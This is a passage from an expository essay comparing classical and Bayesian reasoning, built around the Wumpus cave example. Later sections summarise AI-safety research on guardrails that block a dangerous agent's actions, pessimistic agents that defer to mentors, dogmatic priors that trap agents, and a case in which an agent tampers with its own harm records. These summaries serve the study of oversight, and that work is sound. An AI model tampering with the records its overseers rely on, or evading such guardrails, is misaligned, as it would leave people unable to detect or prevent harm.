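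The theorem matters when the agent has no prior and wants one that expresses ignorance. The objection from description therefore still applies to an agent that counts all caves equally because it has no better information, but not to an agent that knows how the cave was made.

### Weights that come from the world

The rules of the textbook game set the pit density at 0.2. If a program placed the pits with that probability, an agent that uses 0.2 is describing the program, and an agent that counts all caves equally has the wrong prior. The factory's cubes also come from a particular process. If its machines cut edges to lengths spread evenly between 0 and 2 cm, the correct answer is 1/2, and anyone could find this out by measuring enough cubes.

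Doctors often get priors from the world too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a diagnosis that accounts for how common each illness is among people like the patient. An agent that has played before could estimate the pit density in the same way. Suppose it has seen 100 squares in similar caves and 20 of them held pits. Carnap's formula then gives the next square a 20.6% chance of a pit if $\lambda$ is 2 and 22.7% if it is 10, so the choice of $\lambda$ hardly matters with this much experience.

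In physics, some weights could not have been worked out in advance. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If every arrangement counts equally, as in Keynes's preferred method, the particles are in the same state half the time. If every possible set of totals for the two states counts equally, as in Carnap's, they are in the same state two-thirds of the time. No known particles follow the first pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second, known as Bose–Einstein statistics. Electrons follow a third, Fermi–Dirac statistics, in which two particles never share a state.

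This reply is limited because knowing how often each fact occurs may not be enough. The agent also needs to know how often the facts occur together. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) traces this problem to the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, whose general method often gives a range of probabilities instead of a single value. If the agent knows only that [2,2] and [3,1] each have a 20% chance of holding a pit, the chance that both do could be anything from 0 to 20%. It is 4% if the pits are independent, but the two 20% figures don't establish independence, which depends on how the cave was made.

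### How far symmetry can go

When the process is unknown, symmetry may still fix some of the weights. In a puzzle that van Fraassen uses, a traveller wants to cross a river by a network of five bridges, each with an independent 50% chance of having washed away in a storm. A boatman wants to sail through the same network, and can pass only where a bridge has washed away. The network has the same shape for both, so their chances of getting through must be equal. Exactly one of them can get through, so each chance is 1/2.

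The argument depends on each bridge having a 50% chance of washing away. If the chance were only 20%, the two problems would no longer match, and the traveller would get across 91% of the time. Symmetry gives the answer once the starting probabilities are set, but van Fraassen denies that it can supply those probabilities in general.

Experiments sometimes appear to show which states should count equally. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. In the eighteenth century, Buffon assumed that every position and angle of the needle was equally likely, and calculated that it should cross a line with probability $1/\pi$, or about 32%. Experiments agree closely with this figure. But they also test whether people drop needles that way, and someone who always dropped them parallel to the lines would get a different result.

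Jaynes proposed a systematic way to use symmetry. The agent lists the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, such as moving or rotating the whole picture, then looks for weights that none of these changes would affect. In some problems, only one set of weights meets this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this progress on problems like Bertrand's, but notes that a unique answer does not always exist.

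The obvious symmetry in the cave is that any two of the 15 squares can be swapped. Caves with the same number of pits must therefore have the same weight, which is enough to show that [1,3] is safer than [2,2]. The symmetry doesn't determine how much a cave with two pits should weigh compared with a cave with three. Four priors satisfy it but lead to different choices: exactly three pits, a pit density of 0.2, equal weight for every cave, and Carnap's weights.

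An exact prior may also be unnecessary. Keynes describes an argument by the mathematician Henri Poincaré about a wheel divided into many alternating black and white compartments. Almost any smooth distribution for where the wheel stops gives black a probability of about 1/2, because neighbouring compartments have nearly equal chances. Keynes objected that this assumes smoothness without justifying it. Similarly, an agent in the blocked position only needs to know that pits are independent and equally likely in every square, with a probability below about 0.38. It does not need to know that the probability is 0.2.

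### A dispute in early AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence also disagreed about where the probabilities come from. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed that programs should represent knowledge in formal logic. They accepted that such a program would eventually need to handle statements about probability, but opposed attaching a probability to every sentence. They argued that it was unclear how to do this for sentences about "all" or "some" things, and that the information needed to assign the probabilities was not ordinarily available.

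McCarthy and Hayes used a telephone call as an example. Looking up a number and dialling it usually leads to a conversation, but the page may be missing from the phone book, the line may be dead, or the other person may be ill. Nobody can list every such exception. They suggested a rule that the call *normally* succeeds, from which a program could conclude that it will *probably* succeed unless its other information rules this out.

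They called the idea very tentative, and it has a weakness. Their rules treat a conclusion as probable if it follows from several statements together and each of them is probable. In a cave with a density of 0.2, each of the ten distant squares is probably clear, so the rules imply that all ten are probably clear, but the chance of that is only about 11%.

In 1985, when researchers had proposed many alternative ways to handle uncertainty, Peter Cheeseman argued that probability was sufficient and that much of the opposition to it came from treating a probability as a frequency. On the frequency view, a program needs records of many similar cases before it can assign a probability. If a probability instead measures belief given the available evidence, it can also apply to a case that happens only once.

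Cheeseman had already proposed maximum entropy as a way to fill in missing numbers. That answers the complaint that no numbers are available, but the numbers it gives depend on the language used to describe the states. In Halpern and Koller's example, maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 in one language and 7/8 in another, and a program that uses it has to start with one of these languages.

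McCarthy and Hayes were right that a program often lacks the information to assign exact probabilities, but some decisions, such as which square to choose in the sealed cave, require much less information.

### Choosing a language and choosing premises

Halpern and Koller suggest that dependence on language may be partly justified, because whoever designs a program's vocabulary puts knowledge into it. A designer may provide separate words for red, blue and green because those differences matter. Machine-learning researchers have long accepted that a program cannot generalise from examples without some built-in bias, and the choice of language can be one source of that bias.

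They are wary of taking this too far. Suppose two robots have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but neither has observed anything yet. It would be odd if the difference in sensors alone made them disagree about the distance to a tree, or if merely replacing one robot's sensors changed its estimate.

Halpern and Koller propose a compromise in which the designer decides which translations should make no difference. A program might have to give the same answers when "colourful" becomes "red, blue or green", but not when "red" becomes "sparrow". They show how to build methods that meet such a requirement and still assume independence between separate topics. Their construction can start from a set of priors, so the designer doesn't have to pick just one, but still has to judge which translations are reasonable.

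The Bayesian in *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* further argues that the classical agent's conclusions depend on choices too. Whether a fact is determined depends on the agent's premises, which simplify the world. If the rules allowed only one pit per cave, the pit in the blocked position would have to be in [2,2]. The agent could then prove that [1,3] was safe and walk in, whereas without that premise the risk there is 31%.

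Dividing pits into deep and shallow ones leaves every classical proof unchanged but alters the shares of an agent that counts all combinations equally. The classical agent's conclusions change only if a change in its premises alters what is possible. In *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning*, the classical reasoner adds that determined facts are less sensitive than state counts to small errors in the model, though the essay's author doubts this holds in practice. In the blocked position, an agent that uses a density of 0.3 when the true figure is 0.2 overestimates the risk in [1,3] by 11 percentage points but still makes the same choice. An agent that wrongly assumes there is only one pit enters the same square believing it cannot die.

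## False premises, wrong priors and agents that use many priors

A classical agent doesn't use the pit density, so it can't be misled by a wrong value, as a Bayesian agent can. But a false premise can lead a classical agent into a pit even if it reasons correctly. Whether acting on proof is more robust therefore depends on which kind of error is more likely and whether the agent can recover from it.

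### A sensor that misses some breezes

Suppose the agent's sensor misses 5% of breezes but never reports one that isn't there. It reports nothing in [1,1]. The classical agent adds "no breeze in [1,1]" to its list and proves that [1,2] is clear.

At a density of 0.2, neither neighbour of [1,1] holds a pit in 64% of caves, and the sensor rightly stays silent. In the other 36% there is a breeze, and the sensor misses it in 5% of those, or 1.8% of all caves. A pit in [1,2] goes unreported in 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of all caves. The chance of a pit in the "proved safe" square is therefore

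$$\frac{0.01}{0.64 + 0.018} \approx 0.015.$$

If the agent takes 50 steps that each carry this 1.5% risk independently, it dies 53% of the time.

The classical agent could avoid the false premise by recording only what the sensor reported and the rule that a reported breeze is real. Silence would then be consistent with every state, so the agent could not prove either neighbour safe and would never leave [1,1]. Its designer could add the premise that the sensor never misses the same breeze twice in a row. Two silent readings would then count as proof, but if misses are independent, that premise is false for one breeze in 400.

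A Bayesian agent can use a *noise model*, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. When the sensor is silent, the agent multiplies the weight of each state with a breeze by 0.05 instead of ruling it out, and leaves the other weights unchanged. This gives a risk of 1.5%, which the agent can compare with its risk threshold. The agent can also work out what a second reading is worth. If misses are independent, a second silent reading lowers the risk to 0.08%, and the agent has about a 4% chance of dying over 50 such steps. If one blocked sensor would cause both misses, the second reading is worth much less.

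The noise model also separates squares that the classical agent treats as equally safe. Suppose the agent feels a breeze in [2,1], then goes to [1,2] and feels nothing:

| Square | Classical agent, trusting the sensor | Bayesian agent with the noise model |
|---|---|---|
| [1,3] | proved clear | 2.6% chance of a pit |
| [2,2] | proved clear | 7.2% chance of a pit |
| [3,1] | proved to hold a pit | 94.3% chance of a pit |

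The classical agent has no reason to prefer [1,3] to [2,2], although [2,2] is almost three times as dangerous.

### When observations contradict each other

Suppose the agent waits in [1,2] for another turn and this time feels a breeze. The classical agent's list now contains both "no breeze in [1,2]" and "breeze in [1,2]". No state is consistent with both, so every statement holds vacuously in all consistent states.

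The agent can derive any statement in two steps. From "breeze in [1,2]" it follows that there is a breeze in [1,2] or [2,2] is clear. The list also contains "no breeze in [1,2]", so [2,2] must be clear. The same two steps prove that [2,2] holds a pit. The agent's rule is to enter any square it can prove safe, and it can now prove every square safe, so the rule no longer protects it. When it found a contradiction in its list, it could drop one of the sentences involved, but logic alone doesn't determine which one.

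A Bayesian agent that treats its sensor as perfect does no better. It has multiplied every state's weight by 0, so calculating a state's share of the total means dividing 0 by 0. The noise model prevents this. States without a breeze in [1,2] drop out, because the sensor never gives false alarms. In every remaining state the first reading was a miss with a 5% chance, so that factor cancels. The agent is back in the blocked position, with the same risks as if its sensor had worked the first time.

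Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Factored Probabilistic Belief Tracking*, tested noise models in a variant of Minesweeper where the agent has to map the mines instead of clearing the board. The agent moves at random, and each move fails 10% of the time. At each square it receives a count of the mines in that square and its neighbours, but each square's contribution to the count is wrong 10% of the time. On a 6 × 6 board, a program that calculated the probabilities exactly labelled squares as mined or clear with 97% to 98% accuracy, leaving about a tenth of them unlabelled because neither label was probable enough. A cruder method that rounds probabilities to powers of ten was right only 67% to 69% of the time. In ordinary Minesweeper, where clues are never wrong, the crude method had won as many games on small boards as the exact one.

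These programs used the true error rates. A Bayesian agent that assumed a 1% miss rate for a sensor whose true miss rate is 5% would underestimate the risk in [1,2] by a factor of about five.

### Priors that evidence cannot correct

The worst mistake in a prior is giving the actual state zero weight, because no evidence can then raise that weight. The Bayesian agent that trusts its sensor completely makes this mistake by giving zero weight to the possibility that the sensor misses something.

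This mistake is easy to avoid in a small cave but harder in larger problems. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg (1993) repeats an estimate by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that an agent prepared to update on any combination of 30 pieces of evidence needs about a billion probabilities. Kyburg adds that when there are infinitely many possibilities, an agent that gives weight to only finitely many is in effect certain that the others are false. Yet many Bayesians hold that nobody should be certain of something that might be wrong.

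An agent that assumes too low a pit density can lose points even when none of its prior weights is zero. Suppose the true density is 0.5 but the agent assumes 0.1, and survival gains 1,000 points while death loses 1,000. In the blocked position, the agent calculates a 17% risk of a pit in [1,3] and expects to gain 651 points by stepping in. The true risk is 60%, so the step loses 200 points on average. The classical agent, which never uses the density, leaves the cave and scores 0. The Bayesian agent could correct its error over many caves if it treated the density as uncertain and gave some weight to higher values.

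Some priors give every possibility a positive weight and still prevent the agent from learning. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct one for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Their *dogmatic prior* works as follows:

1. Choose any habit that a program could carry out, such as always pressing the left button.
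2. Imagine a "hell" world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else.
3. Give this world most of the weight, and share the rest among all the other environments.

While the agent keeps to its habit, the hell world predicts exactly what the ordinary mixture of environments predicts, so no observation changes its weight. Suppose this weight is 99% and the agent's value for any future lies between 0 and 1. Breaking the habit can then be worth at most about 0.01. If the agent expects more than that from keeping the habit, keeping it is the only optimal choice, and the agent never finds out that the hell world isn't real.

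The agent makes no calculation errors and always gives the true environment positive weight. Leike and Hutter also prove that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for *any* way of behaving, some prior makes that behavior the only optimal one. We can therefore predict little about what an optimal Bayesian agent will do without knowing its prior. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem extends to any Bayesian agent that considers environments with irreversible mistakes, if the weights in its prior can be chosen freely.

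One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected rewards justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Eventually, the agent picks a hypothesis that recommends breaking the habit. But exploring is a poor remedy when mistakes can be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Trying both actions doesn't help, because the agent cannot undo the bad one, and it misses the high reward if it tries neither.

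### Keeping a set of priors

An agent that isn't sure of its prior can keep several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such an agent to a committee whose members each hold a definite prior. When the agent observes something, each member updates their prior separately. The philosopher Isaac Levi called the set of priors a *credal set*, and the statistician Peter Walley developed much of the mathematics.

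In an example from Kyburg, one urn contains one white and one black ball, and a second contains one white and two black. Someone picks an urn and draws a black ball. If both urns were equally likely to be picked, the probability that the ball came from the first is 3/7. If the agent knows only that each urn had at least a 20% chance of being picked, its probability for the first urn ranges from 20% to 80% before the draw and from 16% to 75% afterwards.

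In the cave, suppose the agent knows only that the pit density lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. In the blocked position, its risk then runs from 0.17 to 0.60 in [1,3] and from 0.80 to 0.92 in [2,2]. With 1,000 points at stake either way, the expected values are:

| Option | Density 0.1 | Density 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter [1,3] | 651 | −200 | −200 |
| Enter [2,2] | −835 | −600 | −835 |
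| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed choosing the option whose lowest expected value, over all the priors in the set, is highest. An agent that follows this rule leaves. If someone seals the exit, it enters [1,3] or the equally risky [3,1], since a lowest expected value of −200 is better than one of −835. With the exit open, it would enter [1,3] only if the loss from death were below about 667 points.

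Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one of the priors. Here it permits both leaving and entering [1,3], and rules out [2,2]. Walley's rule discards an option only if some other option is better under every prior, which gives the same result here. Neither rule determines whether the agent should leave, so the agent needs another way to decide.

Keeping a set of priors is different from averaging over them. An agent that first gave pit densities of 0.1 and 0.5 equal probability would raise the probability of the 0.5 density to 64% after feeling the breezes. It would then estimate a 45% risk of a pit in [1,3] and step in.

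If the set contains only one prior, every rule above reduces to the ordinary Bayesian rule. If it contains every possible prior, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule reduces to the classical one. A square that the agent can prove safe has no risk under any prior that fits the observations. Any other square has a worst-case risk of 100%, because some prior in the set puts all its weight on a state that fits the observations and has a pit there. In the sealed cave, this is true of all three squares, so this agent is as stuck as the classical one.

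The worst-case rule stops ranking one square above the other even when the set is narrower than that. Suppose the agent allows any density strictly between 0 and 1. The risks in [1,3] and [2,2] can then both be arbitrarily close to 100%, so the rule treats the squares as equal, even though [1,3] is safer at every one of those densities. Walley's rule still discards [2,2] because it compares options one prior at a time.

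Sets of priors can also explain choices that no single prior can. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. The worst-case rule recommends both choices, because red has a chance of exactly 1/3 while blue could have none, and "blue or yellow" has a chance of exactly 2/3 while "red or yellow" could have as little as 1/3. However, people may have other reasons for choosing this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that they suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the odds.

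### Objections to sets of priors

*Dilation* occurs when an observation widens an agent's range of probabilities, whatever the observation turns out to be. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, an agent knows nothing about whether a statement is true, so its probability for the statement runs from 0 to 1. Someone writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. Before the toss, the agent's probability for heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads exactly when the statement is true, and the agent's probability for heads now also runs from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

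White finds it absurd that the agent should lose a precise probability by looking at something that seems irrelevant. Defenders reply that each member of the committee updates correctly. A member who was already confident that the statement was true has evidence for heads.

Dilation can also change the agent's decisions. Suppose a bet on heads wins 15 points or loses 10. Before looking at the coin, the agent expects to gain 2.5 points, so it accepts. After looking, its worst-case expectation is a loss of 10, so it refuses. If it knows this in advance, it should be willing to give up to 2.5 points to avoid a free look. A Bayesian agent with a single prior never expects free information to make it worse off.

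A second objection is that an agent can't learn if its set of priors is too wide. If the set contains every prior, the agent's probability for a pit in the next square still ranges from 0 to 1 after it has crossed a thousand clear squares. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that an agent with a slightly narrower set can learn. Another proposal is to remove priors that made the evidence extremely improbable.

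Adam Elga's objection concerns a series of decisions. An agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias will be offered two bets in turn. Bet A loses 10 points on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees 5 points, but an agent that judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* and other replies argued that some decision rules for sets of priors do forbid refusing both, and Elga later conceded the point. An agent using the worst-case rule also avoids the mistake if it plans ahead. It takes A because it knows it will then take B, which replaces a possible loss of 10 points with a certain gain of 5.

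The worst-case rule can be too cautious, since a single pessimistic prior can rule out an option. It can also allow too much risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that these rules protect against ignorance of the probabilities but still judge outcomes by their average, so an agent may accept a severe risk if it knows the risk precisely. In the cave, an agent certain that the density is 0.2 has only one prior and accepts a 31% chance of death at even odds. The paper therefore uses separate settings for the width of the set of probabilities and the weight given to the worst outcomes.

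### A pessimist that learns

A learning agent needs a set of priors or models that is wide enough to make it cautious but narrow enough to let it learn from evidence. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses the evidence to set this width. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates each model's weight after every observation. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of the total weight. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

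Pessimism alone would stop the agent from trying anything new, so it can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose for it. It does this when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent's own cautious plan would, or when all the agent's plans have a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plans eventually do at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

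Their main safety result is that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. The proof keeps the agent away from disasters with the same idea that traps Leike and Hutter's agent in a bad habit, the dogmatic prior. For each event, the agent's list includes a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can favor the true model over this one, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If the models the agent considers cover a large enough share of the total weight, they always include this one. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

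The required pessimism can be extreme. Let $\beta$ be the share of the weight that the agent considers, $w$ the prior weight of the true model, and $c$ the weight of the zero-reward model relative to the true one. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If $w$ is 1% and $c$ is one in a thousand, keeping this bound at 1% requires the agent to consider models that together hold all but one ten-millionth of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control could first raise the weight of the true model. The agent also avoids beneficial events that have never happened before, unless the mentor causes them first. The proof assumes that the true model is on the list and that rewards in the real world never fall below some positive minimum. Running the agent is practical only with very simple lists of models.

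### Bounds on the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of caution to a *guardrail*, a check that blocks another agent's actions if they seem too dangerous. The correct theory of the world is unknown but assumed to be among those the guardrail considers. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide a danger that the correct theory predicts. The highest prediction of harm can't be lower than the correct theory's, but it might come from a very implausible theory. The guardrail therefore uses the highest prediction among theories that are still plausible.

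The first of the two main bounds applies when observations are independent and come from the same source. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted chance of harm. After enough observations, that theory's predicted chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

The second bound allows observations to depend on earlier ones, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees. The guardrail ranks theories by probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept. Both bounds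 require the true theory to have some prior weight. To use the second, a designer needs to know roughly how much.

The researchers tested these guardrails on an agent choosing among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. All 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at first. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each version ran for 10,000 games of up to 25 steps.

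With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predictions of all the theories. To guarantee the bound with 95% probability in this test, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, which is well into the overcautious range. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

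Faulty sensors also cause trouble. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the system *records* harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so more data before then will not help identify the correct one. The guardrail can keep both theories, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

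### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a trained system would report such probabilities honestly. The proposed predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian's probabilities from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much.

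They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. The second is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that by at most 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. The theorem does not establish that the two numbers are small, but the researchers argue that they should be, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training does not reward.

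The result measures safety by the Bayesian's probabilities, not by the real-world risk. In the cave, it would help against a predictor that calculates a 31% risk and reports 1%, but not against one that calculates and reports 17% because its prior assumed too low a density. The paper explicitly excludes bad priors and insufficient data from its scope.

Other researchers have applied sets of probabilities to the theory of learning agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that judge each choice by its lowest expected reward over a set of models. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) returns to AIXI, some of whose hypotheses stop predicting at some point and leave part of the probability unassigned. A common interpretation is that this missing probability is the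 agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it can just as naturally be treated as total ignorance about what happens next, and they use imprecise probability theory to calculate expected values on that basis.

Plaut and colleagues use an agent that has no prior. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, as does the rate at which it asks for help, even when some mistakes are irreversible. They measure the shortfall against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee compares the agent and the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an agent could meet this guarantee even after an irreversible mistake had left it little reward to earn.

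Instead of a prior, the agent needs a reliable mentor and a measure of how similar two situations are, and advice about one situation must apply to similar ones. Learning can also be very slow. Halving the guaranteed upper limit on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many steps if situations differ along one dimension, and about four million times as many if they differ along ten.

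## Whether a share of possible states is reason enough to act

An agent with a prior can calculate that 31% of the states consistent with the blocked position have a pit in [1,3]. A classical reasoner can accept this calculation and still refuse to act on it, because it describes a set of possible caves and the agent is in only one of them. *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* treats "shares count as knowledge" as an extra axiom that reasoners may accept or reject, and expresses doubt that anyone will ever establish which choice is right.

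In addition to logic, the proposal requires a reasoner to have a way to measure the size of a set of states and to let that size guide its decisions. Someone could accept the first requirement without the second.

A person can reject the axiom without contradiction. But we can compare rules for acting by what happens to the agents that follow them. The main arguments for the axiom are based on such comparisons, using long-run results, bets, and whether some other rule does better whatever the actual state is.

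### Long-run results

Suppose a program generates 10,000 caves at the textbook pit density of 0.2. The agent will end up in the blocked position in about 1,485 of them. An agent that always enters [1,3] when blocked will fall into a pit and die in about 461 of those caves, while one that always enters [2,2] will die in about 1,280.

The same reasoning works for any decision. If we group the caves by what the agent observes, the agent cannot tell the caves in a group apart, so its rule has to treat them alike. Within each group, the option with the highest expected value gives the highest average score, so a rule that always takes that option has the highest possible overall average. This is why the Bayesian agent outscored the classical one in the earlier example with an open exit and a 1,000-point penalty for death.

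The argument assumes that the agent's prior matches the process that made the caves. An agent that assumes too low a density can do worse than one that leaves.

Averaging also requires a series of cases, and there may be several to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example in which 3% of smokers and 0.1% of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer. Neither figure is obviously the risk for a smoker who exercises regularly. For the textbook cave, the natural series is all the caves the program could make that would produce the same observations. But a real patient belongs to many groups, and doctors may have no figures for the narrowest one.

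A further doubt is that an agent that falls into a pit cannot make up the loss in later caves, so it may not matter to the agent which rule does best over thousands of them. Applying the long-run result to a single choice requires an extra premise, which is close to the axiom itself. The premise has some support, though, because the agent in the sealed cave has to choose, and no other rule has a better long-run record than entering [1,3] or [3,1].

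### Bets that lose whatever happens

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed a different argument, which does not depend on a series of cases. It treats an agent's degree of belief as a price. If an agent is 31% confident that [1,3] holds a pit, then 31 points is its fair price for a ticket that pays 100 points if the pit exists, and it should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

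Suppose an agent uses inconsistent priors. It counts the five pit patterns equally to get a 60% chance of a pit in [1,3], but weights the caves by pit density to get a 69% chance that the square is clear. It then buys a ticket for 60 points that pays 100 if there is a pit, and another for 69 points that pays 100 if the square is clear. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 129 points, gets back 100, and loses 29 whether or not there is a pit.

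Prices that are too low also guarantee a loss. If the agent prices the "pit" ticket at 31 and the "clear" ticket at 40, someone can buy both for 71 points and collect 100. To avoid a sure loss, the two prices have to add up to 100.

Extending this to more complicated bets shows that an agent's prices must obey all the basic rules of probability. Conversely, an agent whose prices obey these rules cannot face a sure loss, because each ticket's price then equals its expected payout. Any set of bets therefore has an expected gain of zero, whereas a set that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain.

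The argument rules out inconsistent probabilities but gives no reason to prefer one consistent set over another. The three priors compared earlier put the chance of a pit in [1,3] at 28%, 31% and 60%. An agent can use any of them without a sure loss, as long as it prices the "clear" ticket at 72, 69 or 40 points respectively.

The betting argument doesn't work against the classical agent either. An agent that never bets on an undetermined fact cannot lose such a bet. An agent that keeps a set of priors can also escape the argument by using separate prices for buying and selling. If it thinks the density is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, it can buy the "pit" ticket for up to 17 points, sell it for 60 or more, and refuse to trade in between. The argument assumes that the agent will take either side of a bet at a single price, and a classical agent has no reason to accept this while it can decline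 to bet. In the sealed cave, it can no longer decline, because every move is a bet on where the pits are.

### Rules that no other rule beats

In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1947) compared rules by their average loss in each possible state, without assuming any prior. He then considered the set of all rules that are best for some prior. Under weak conditions, this set is *essentially complete*, which means that for any rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every state.

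One rule *beats* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In problems with finitely many states and options, every rule that no other rule beats is Bayesian for some prior.

The earlier example of the ten miners shows why. Each plan has two results, the number of miners saved if they are in shaft A and the number saved if they are in shaft B. Blocking A gives (10, 0), blocking B gives (0, 10), and blocking neither gives (9, 9).

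1. Plot the three results as points on a graph. Choosing between plans at random gives every point on or inside the triangle they form.
2. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block gives (5, 5). Blocking neither beats it.
3. The unbeaten plans lie on the two outer edges, which run from (10, 0) to (9, 9) and from (9, 9) to (0, 10).
4. Through any point on these edges, it is possible to draw a straight line that has the whole triangle on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight to each state.
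5. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a prior for which the plan is best. The line along the first edge gives shaft A a weight of 0.9, at which blocking A and blocking neither are equally good.

With three states, the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, but the proof is much the same. With infinitely many states, some unbeaten rules fit only "priors" whose weights add up to infinity.

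The result excludes too little to show that everyone should be a Bayesian. Blocking A, blocking B and blocking neither are all unbeaten, so it doesn't help the rescuers choose among them. In the earlier cave example with an open exit and a 1,000-point penalty for death, an agent that assumes a pit density of 0.5 goes on if it can prove a square safe and leaves if it is blocked. The classical agent does the same, so its rule is also Bayesian for some prior.

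Even picking one of the three squares at random in the sealed cave passes the test. Suppose the pattern with pits only in [1,3] and [3,1] has a weight of 2, and the other four patterns have a weight of 1 each. Every square then has a 4/6 chance of holding a pit, so no choice does better on average than a random pick. Because every pattern has some weight, a rule that dominated the random pick would do better on average under this prior, so no rule dominates it. Waiting to drown fails the test because it is dominated.

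The prior that justifies the random pick makes pits in [1,3] and [3,1] twice as likely as pits in [1,3] and [2,2], so an agent that considers the squares alike cannot use it. But this objection rests on the agent's knowledge of the cave, not on Wald's theorem.

### Acting only on what one knows

Some philosophers object to the axiom because they think a claim should serve as someone's reason for acting only if that person knows it to be true. Hawthorne and Stanley propose this rule in *Knowledge and Action* and support it with the way people criticise each other. For instance, a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if the doctor was very confident and the needle turns out to be safe.

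Hawthorne and Stanley's best-known example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for the ticket, and the holder reasons: "I will lose, so if I keep the ticket I will get nothing. If I sell it, I will get a cent. So I ought to sell." The first premise is 99.99% likely to be true, yet the reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley explain this by saying that the ticket holder doesn't *know* that the ticket will lose.

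A Bayesian also rejects the sale. The ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000, so it is worth 50 cents on average. The mistake was to go from "I lose in 99.99% of cases" to "I will lose", which ignored the 0.01% of cases that give the ticket its value.

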